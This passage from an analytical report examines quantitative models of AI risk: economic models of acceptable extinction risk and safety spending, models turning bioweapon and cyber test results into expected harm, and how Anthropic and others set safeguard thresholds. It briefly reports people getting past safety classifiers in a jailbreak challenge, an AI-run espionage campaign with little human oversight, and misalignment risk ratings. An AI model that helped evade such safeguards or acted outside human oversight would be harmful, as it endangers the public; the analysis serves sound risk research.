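The last column reflects how little people can gain from higher consumption when γ is 2. A year of life is worth 6 units at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that last unit anyway. The gain from living longer has no such ceiling, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

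Jones later cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. With γ at 2, both estimates are above the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, and well below it if AI also doubles life expectancy. So anyone using this model to decide whether to go ahead should spend at least as much effort on what AI will do for medicine as on refining the estimated probability of disaster. Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With much less discounting and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the medical gains but rises from 30% to 91% with them.

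Some people would reject the exercise at an earlier step, because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people feel otherwise.

### How much to spend on safety

In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, AI is coming anyway, and the decision is how much consumption to give up to make it safer. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If B is the present value of the future that survivors enjoy, the person maximises

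u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × B

The last dollar spent on safety should cost as much in lost consumption today as it gains in expected survival, so u′(c) = −δ′(x) × B, where δ′(x) is the change in risk per extra dollar. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, V is about 180. With δ at 1% and ε at 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones puts no weight on future generations here. The size of the result comes from the ordinary value of a life: avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

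In the full model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The model assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it is unavoidable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation over wide ranges for these inputs. Optimal spending averaged more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases at least 1% was justified.

Jones's result depends heavily on the assumption about how much the spending reduces risk. With the baseline numbers, Jones's equations imply that spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk. If it removed less than about 15%, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones has no data on this share and draws it at random from between 0 and 99%. The share is another version of r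 in the break-even formula.

Still, a government could learn something from the paper without knowing r precisely. If it spends almost nothing on AI safety, estimates of 1% and 15% of GDP both imply that it should spend more, and it can start with the cheapest measures and see whether they work. But the model treats safety spending as a single quantity, so a ministry that accepted the argument would still not know whether to fund research, inspectors or vaccine factories.

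### Waiting

The one-time version of Jones's growth model has no option to wait, though Jones points out that delay may be best while research is still making AI safer. As a rough calculation, suppose AI will raise growth from 2% to 10%. Waiting a year then leaves consumption about 8% lower in every later year than it would have been without the delay. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the wait is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 8%/6, or about 1.3 percentage points. With GATE's 23% growth, the reduction would have to be about 3.5 points. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different rates of economic growth.

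In an essay for effective altruists, also called *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to the choice of how long to pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction, because the code had sometimes returned an answer that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the code fixed, some pause was worthwhile in cases where the original table had none. An official who had relied on the table could have rejected a pause because of a bug. GATE carries a similar danger, since Epoch warns in its documentation that the solver becomes unreliable for some settings.

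Other economists have reached different conclusions about speed. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Jones cites, argue that society may do better to adopt a transformative technology late if the damage could be irreversible. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster growth may be safer, because it shortens the period in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on protection. In 2025, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner published a broader framework for weighing AI's benefits against the risk of extinction.

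### Who has used them

Epoch built GATE for policymakers as well as economists and AI researchers, and anyone can run it on a website. Its documented users are mostly people who study AI or economic growth. The economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote long reviews for Epoch, and Jones was among those who gave feedback. In February 2026 Epoch used the model to test whether an AI agent, Claude Code, could do its staff's work. The agent built a working copy of the website, but the copy's projections were badly off.

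Jones's papers have circulated more widely. *The AI Dilemma* appeared in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, and the spending paper became a chapter in a book on the economics of transformative AI. Jones drew on both for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk whose slides are on the website of the Hoover Institution, a think tank with close ties to Republican policymakers. Campaigners have also used the spending figures. A pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), cited them to argue that the world should spend over a thousand times more on AI safety. The post converted 1–8% of US GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion.

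None of this reaches even the lowest rung of the scale of influence, though officials may have used the models privately.

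## How do newer models turn test results into expected harm?

AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score is a warning, but anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how much harm is likely to follow. Since 2025, three research groups have proposed models that connect test results to harm. Each covers a narrow kind of deliberate misuse and, unlike Carlsmith's chain and MTAIR, uses an input that people can measure again when a new AI system comes out.

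### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled a single danger for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. A "lone wolf", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six parameters:

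expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection. R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti puts E at 20% and D at 2.5 million, and estimates the other four separately for three groups of people.

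In the main scenario, an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to the system lets an extra 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, it helps such graduates write attack plans that judges appointed by the US national security community rate at 7 out of 9 on average. The table gives Righetti's best guesses, with an arrow where the AI changes them.

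| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's own tables label O as the share who are caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

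Without the AI, about 20,000 biologists could carry out an attack (150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67). At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they make about 0.006 attempts a year. The other two groups add about 0.002. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year. The same steps with the AI give 1.1%. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives almost the same results, 0.15% and 1.05%. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the added people are less likely to try than the biologists.

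Only about a third of the increase in risk comes directly from the laboratory trial. If the graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the table gives a yearly chance of about 0.5%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the same AI would also help biologists and people without a science degree, and that more people would try an attack if it became easier. Both assumptions are plausible, but the trial doesn't measure either. The test of attack plans doesn't change any number in the table, because Righetti assumes that the AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who now reach that stage.

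The evidence is weakest for R. Historical cases of people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Righetti also uses the rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate presidents as a stand-in, which suggests 0.1. In a survey of biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some of the answers seemed unreasonably high. That may be right, but the result is proportional to R, and testing an AI system can't determine how many people want to cause an epidemic.

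### What the reviewers changed

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Each was asked to spend about five hours on the task. The table shows median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate by | Yearly chance of an epidemic without the AI | With the AI | Expected deaths per year without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
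| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to the report's own, which is fair for the level of risk, given how wide the ranges are. But a decision about safeguards depends on how much risk AI adds, and those estimates differ widely. Righetti's figures imply 12,000 extra deaths a year, compared with 6,000 from the full panel's figures and 2,000 from the experts'. The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's.

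Righetti converts deaths into money at $8.75 million per life, the value that the US disaster agency FEMA uses. The 12,000 extra deaths come to about $100 billion a year. On the same basis, the full panel's estimate comes to about $53 billion and the experts' to about $18 billion. A safeguard that cost society $3 billion a year and removed a tenth of the extra risk would be worth buying on Righetti's estimate or the full panel's, but not on the experts'. If it cost $100 million instead, it would be worth buying on all three.

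The $100 billion estimate may also be too low. It uses Righetti's median death figures, but expected cost depends on the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape that Righetti often assumes for the inputs, the published ranges imply averages about four times as high as the medians. The AI would then add roughly 50,000 deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion.

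Righetti also considers an AI that helps find more dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because each epidemic could be much worse. The six experts gave a higher figure of 68,000 for this scenario.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The model of bioterrorism has almost no past attacks to draw on. Cybercrime is common, which makes it a better place to test this kind of modelling. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing secrets. Each model calculates

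expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team splits the chance of success into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and assumes that every step must succeed. It first uses incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, then has a specialist check the estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report testing this check by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

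*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, had proposed using benchmark scores to represent AI capability, with experts estimating the link to risk until better evidence was available. The nine models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, the team picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, it asks experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

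Collecting these estimates takes a lot of expert time. Even one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Some answers were still odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

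For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible ones. The team also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the nine people. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the people's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. SaferAI acknowledges that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

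### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. To measure each factor's contribution, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the factors' increases. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the chance of success, damage rises eightfold. Since 2 × 4 = 2¹ × 2² = 2³, the number of attackers accounts for one-third of the increase and the chance of success for two-thirds.

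The more practical results are about bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers most often fail. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining greater control of a machine they had entered than moving from it to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving to other machines was harder. Getting in at all was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it mattered relatively less once the AI could solve every benchmark task. A company could use these results to decide which network defenses to spend more on, which a figure for total damage would not help it do.

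The two scenarios in which AI appeared to *reduce* risk were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. The team also found that part of the apparent reduction was an artefact of how the language model expressed uncertainty. The baseline allowed for a small chance of very large damage, but the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, and cutting off the upper end lowers the average.

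Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They also point out that someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its effect on total cyber risk, which nine narrow scenarios don't cover.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

One critic told SaferAI's researchers that they were asking experts the wrong questions. The critic would instead describe the AI system to experts in detail and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. Experts answering that question can consider anything that seems important, including factors that a fixed formula omits. For example, they might consider that profitable attacks attract more attackers, that victims who lose a lot of money improve their defences, and that software companies can use AI to find their own flaws first. The critic was happy for experts to build models to explain their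 answers, but did not want a formula to produce the answer.

The researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. The critic thought this was a bad sign, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that disagreement doesn't show up in the organisers' formula. The researchers answered that people asked about the total may be imagining different attacks, and so partly disagreeing about what the question means. They also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking up a question improved the estimates, but admitted that these might not apply to their kind of model.

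Murray and colleagues had already conceded much of the critic's case in SaferAI's methodology paper. They write that any set of specific pathways will inevitably miss possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. They also warn that experts who estimate small steps may each picture a different way of carrying them out, so the combined result may not describe any coherent attack.

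Righetti's survey offers a little evidence on the dispute. The reviewers first estimated the parameters, then saw the model's result, and finally gave an overall judgement that could differ from it. Several did differ, but Righetti found that the model was a good approximation overall. This is a weak test, because people who have just seen an answer tend to stay close to it. A better test would ask one group for parameter estimates and another for overall judgements, then compare the results from both with later losses. SaferAI wants to use both methods and check one against the other, but had not had the time or money to do so.

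Which method is better depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether AI-assisted crime justifies a large programme of safeguards mainly needs an estimate of total damage, and the critic is probably right that estimating it directly is at least as good and takes much less work. But choosing between two safeguards requires knowing which step each would block and how much that would help, and a direct estimate of total damage doesn't include that information.

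### Independence and fixed defences

The critic's examples point to two assumptions that affect the totals. One is that the factors vary independently. Suppose each of the four factors in a cyber model is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they vary independently, their product averages 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If they always rise and fall together, the product is either 1 or 81 and averages 41.

SaferAI's models avoid part of this problem. Experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together. But the models don't link how profitable an attack is to how many people attempt it. The researchers said they could add such links, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link was, and bad estimates might make the results worse than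 leaving the links out.

In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to attempt an attack to one in a million leaves deaths below 33,000. Raising both takes the total above 100,000. If an AI that makes attacks easier also makes them more tempting, an analyst who varies one input at a time will badly underestimate the danger.

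People skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory are also more likely to succeed outside it, much as skill linked the two steps in the blackout example. Reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, and Righetti raised the estimate of O to allow for it. However, the report gives the adjusted rate for novices as 50% in the text but 26% or 33% in the tables. If the rate were 50% for both groups without a PhD, the chance of an epidemic with the AI would be almost 2% a year instead of about 1%.

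The other assumption is that defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a good reason to expect damage to rise at first, but a weaker reason to hold defences fixed at every level of AI ability, including levels no system had reached. The cyber models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards. Righetti leaves out new safeguards on purpose, so that decision-makers can see what those safeguards might be worth.

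Assuming that defences stay fixed makes the totals too high if defenders respond, and assuming independence usually makes them too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

SaferAI suggests accounting for safeguards simply by multiplying the increase in risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. If safeguards kept 80% of attackers from getting any real help, they would remove roughly 80% of the increase in risk. That percentage could be used as r in the break-even formula, but only if attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. A company that blocks dangerous requests removes much less risk if a competitor's system will answer them.

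### Have AI systems outgrown the benchmarks?

A benchmark can be used to distinguish systems only while the best of them still fail some of its tasks. Murray and colleagues therefore required the top scores on their benchmarks to be well below the maximum. The top scores on Cybench were already rising toward that maximum while they worked. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. By that autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55–60%, and another gain of that size would bring the score to nearly 100%. BountyBench had more room left, with a best score of 12.5%.

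AI systems have become far more capable since then. Cybench very likely no longer distinguishes between the best of them, and the 2025 BountyBench scores are too old to show how close current systems are to the maximum score. The highest setting in the cyber models, "saturated", represents an AI that solves every task. Two systems that both solve every task therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one is much better at hacking.

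The critic doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about the likely impact of a system such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach. Some of their experts had complained that the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. For example, the phishing scenario depends on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests. The team is now adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

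Trials with human participants, like the one in Righetti's scenario, are closer to the real question. But they are slow and expensive, and each result applies to one AI system, which a newer one may soon replace.

Real incidents have also cast doubt on the language model's estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human oversight. SaferAI's espionage model had put the risk with late-2025 AI below the baseline. The campaign is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI mainly hinders skilled attackers, though it doesn't prove that AI increased the total damage from espionage.

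### Berkeley's phishing network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate their Bayesian network with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over information or access. The case study covers how AI makes messages more convincing, personalized and numerous, as well as AI-based countermeasures. Analysts can update the network as new evidence arrives.

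The white paper uses phishing as an example to show how to turn written findings about a threat into measurable variables and combine them in a structured estimate of risk. It does not propose a definitive threshold, so a company that adopted the method would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

A small example with made-up numbers shows what updating would involve. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system makes phishing much more effective. They run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it does not. After a positive result, the probability is

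0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

Incident reports that were as informative as the test, and independent of it, would raise the probability to 87%. If the company had decided in advance to add safeguards at 50%, the test alone would have changed its decision, but with a threshold of 90% it would not have acted even on both pieces of evidence. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

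## Have AI companies and funders acted on such models?

Most large AI developers publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which risks they test for, which capability thresholds they use, and what they do when a system reaches one. The table compares four of these frameworks.

| Developer and version | What sets off extra safeguards | What counts as severe harm |
|---|---|---|
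| Anthropic, July 2026 | For example, a system that could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon | "Catastrophic" in its ordinary sense; for novel weapons, an event at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A system that widens existing routes to severe harm ("High") or opens new ones ("Critical") | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
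| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", such as enough help with weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No figure |
| Meta, February 2025 | A system that would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophic scenarios | The scenarios themselves, without figures |

OpenAI's figures define which harms count, but not how likely such a harm has to be before the company should act. In the break-even formula, they set a minimum for L but give no value for p, and a risk threshold would need both. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the language of a risk model, but it contains no calculation of expected harm.

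### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections guard against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy called for them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and Anthropic also applied them where it could not rule this out.

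Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4, describes the test that came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
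|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at a multiple of 2.8, and the start of significant extra risk at 5. Opus 4's multiple was 2.53, below both, but Anthropic decided this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It kept the ordinary protections for Sonnet 4.

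The trial's groups were too small to give a conclusive result. Moving both scores to the ends of their stated ranges gives a multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, where Anthropic treated any score over 0.8 as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but they also saw it make errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

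Anthropic used a formal model at some point. It wrote in the system card that it was unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". It did not publish the model there or explain whether the 2.8 and the 5 came from it. If they did, the model had an unusual influence. It supplied the threshold, and Anthropic took the precaution even though the result fell on the safe side, because the margin was thin. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision after reading an internal report on the AI model's abilities and a critique of that report. Those documents may well contain the probabilistic model's output, but the public record shows only that Anthropic cited it, which is the lowest level on the scale of influence.

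Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company set no numerical target because there were no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons, and confident figures for the risk of catastrophe or the expected damage were "not currently feasible". Anthropic instead adopted a "largely qualitative" standard, under which it would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, then put significant obstacles in the way.

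The main obstacle was a set of classifiers, AI filters that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had some good data on how well such filters work. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four got past them on all eight, after about 50 hours of work each on average. To estimate how much of the risk the filters remove, an analyst would need data like this and some idea of how many would-be attackers have that much skill and patience, and how many could simply copy a method someone else had found. Anthropic didn't make that estimate. It rejected a stricter reading of its own standard because extreme measures would cost too much for what they achieved, but it made this cost-benefit judgement without stating the cost or the benefit.

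Better numbers might not have changed the decision. If the extra harm were only a hundredth of GovAI's central estimate, it would still be $1 billion a year, which would justify spending up to $500 million a year on filters that halved it. When the possible loss is that large, a rule of taking precautions unless the danger can be ruled out leads to much the same decision as a break-even calculation. The rule is less useful for deciding how strong the precautions should be or when to relax them.

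A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They could not tell where Anthropic's uplift thresholds came from. One threshold was five times the control score, which for a control score of 25% would be 125%, an impossible result if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and AI systems already had near-perfect scores on most of the public ones. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because the tests barely cover hands-on laboratory skill or the difficulty of getting equipment.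 Four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no biological tests at all.

Ho and Berg's criticism undermines the numbers that went into the ASL-3 decision, but they still thought the decision was largely justified because the evidence did not rule out the danger.

### Risk ratings in words

Before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the world may end up less safe. A risk model would now have to estimate how much difference one company's restraint makes when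 others carry on, as well as how dangerous Anthropic's own models are.

The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain, though not necessarily in numbers, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) that is structured much like a formal model. Anthropic starts from expected catastrophic harm, divides it by type of misalignment, and considers how likely each type is, how much harm it would do and whether the company would stop it in time. But it gives these estimates in phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

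Probabilities expressed in words can't be multiplied into a precise total. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" leaves a 30% to 50% chance of failure. The combined probability is then between 0.3% and 5%, so readers can't tell whether it is above the break-even probability for a given precaution. They can still follow the argument and challenge a particular step, which is an advantage over a single unexplained rating.

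The same difficulty affects changes in the overall rating. In an October pilot report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system called Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general. The two labels don't convey how much riskier "low" is than "very low", so they are not enough to judge whether that response was proportionate.

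Anthropic has also moved its capability threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making these weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they would arguably have met the old one. There may be good reasons for the change, and an estimate of the expected harm at each level of ability would let outsiders judge them.

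### The threshold Anthropic met

One of Anthropic's thresholds does include a number. It covers AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

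Outside reviewers have pressed Anthropic on this threshold. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to be strong evidence. METR then got much more access, and a small team spent 11 weeks going through internal data and interviewing employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the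 benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

The threshold was therefore well inside the margin of error. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its August report that the acceleration was less than twofold, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of that report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself.

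The pace of progress can be measured, though with difficulty. A risk model would have to connect it to harm, for example by estimating how much less time researchers would have to find a dangerous flaw, how likely the flaw would then be to go unnoticed, and what damage it would do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses pace and risk separately. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

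Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did build a small formal model on METR's figure. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. The calculation estimates how much more productive researchers must be if AI progress has doubled:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the difference. In the policy's example, an 81-fold gain with three times the computing power requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth. Cotra used a range of two to three.
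2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's final guess was about ten.

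Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. The model helps interpret the measurement, but its output is research speed and it has no term for harm.

Even so, more depends on the measured pace than on any risk model discussed so far. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and publish its findings subject to outside review. If it also has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it has committed to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It is unclear whether the November finding has changed anything, as Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the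 implications.

### The Future Fund's trigger points

One funder came close to publishing break-even probabilities. In September 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all human work) arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would destroy humanity's future or most of its potential. An argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund said such a change would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

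This applied the idea of value of information. The fund would pay a large prize only if its view changed, and an argument that let it spend $300 million 1% more effectively would have been worth $3 million, twice the top prize. The trigger points can also be used to check whether a given model would have mattered. Carlsmith's original chain gives a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if the systems it describes are possible by 2070. The fund's condition was slightly different, but this figure is just above the fund's 7% trigger point. By the fund's own account, then, adopting the best-known model of AI risk would have roughly halved its estimate without reaching the first big trigger point.

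FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned, ending the contest before the fund could show whether it would keep its promise. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and gave a total of $225,000 to six essays, including "Dissolving AI Risk". Open Philanthropy rewarded essays for informing its thinking and did not name any probabilities that would change its budget.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

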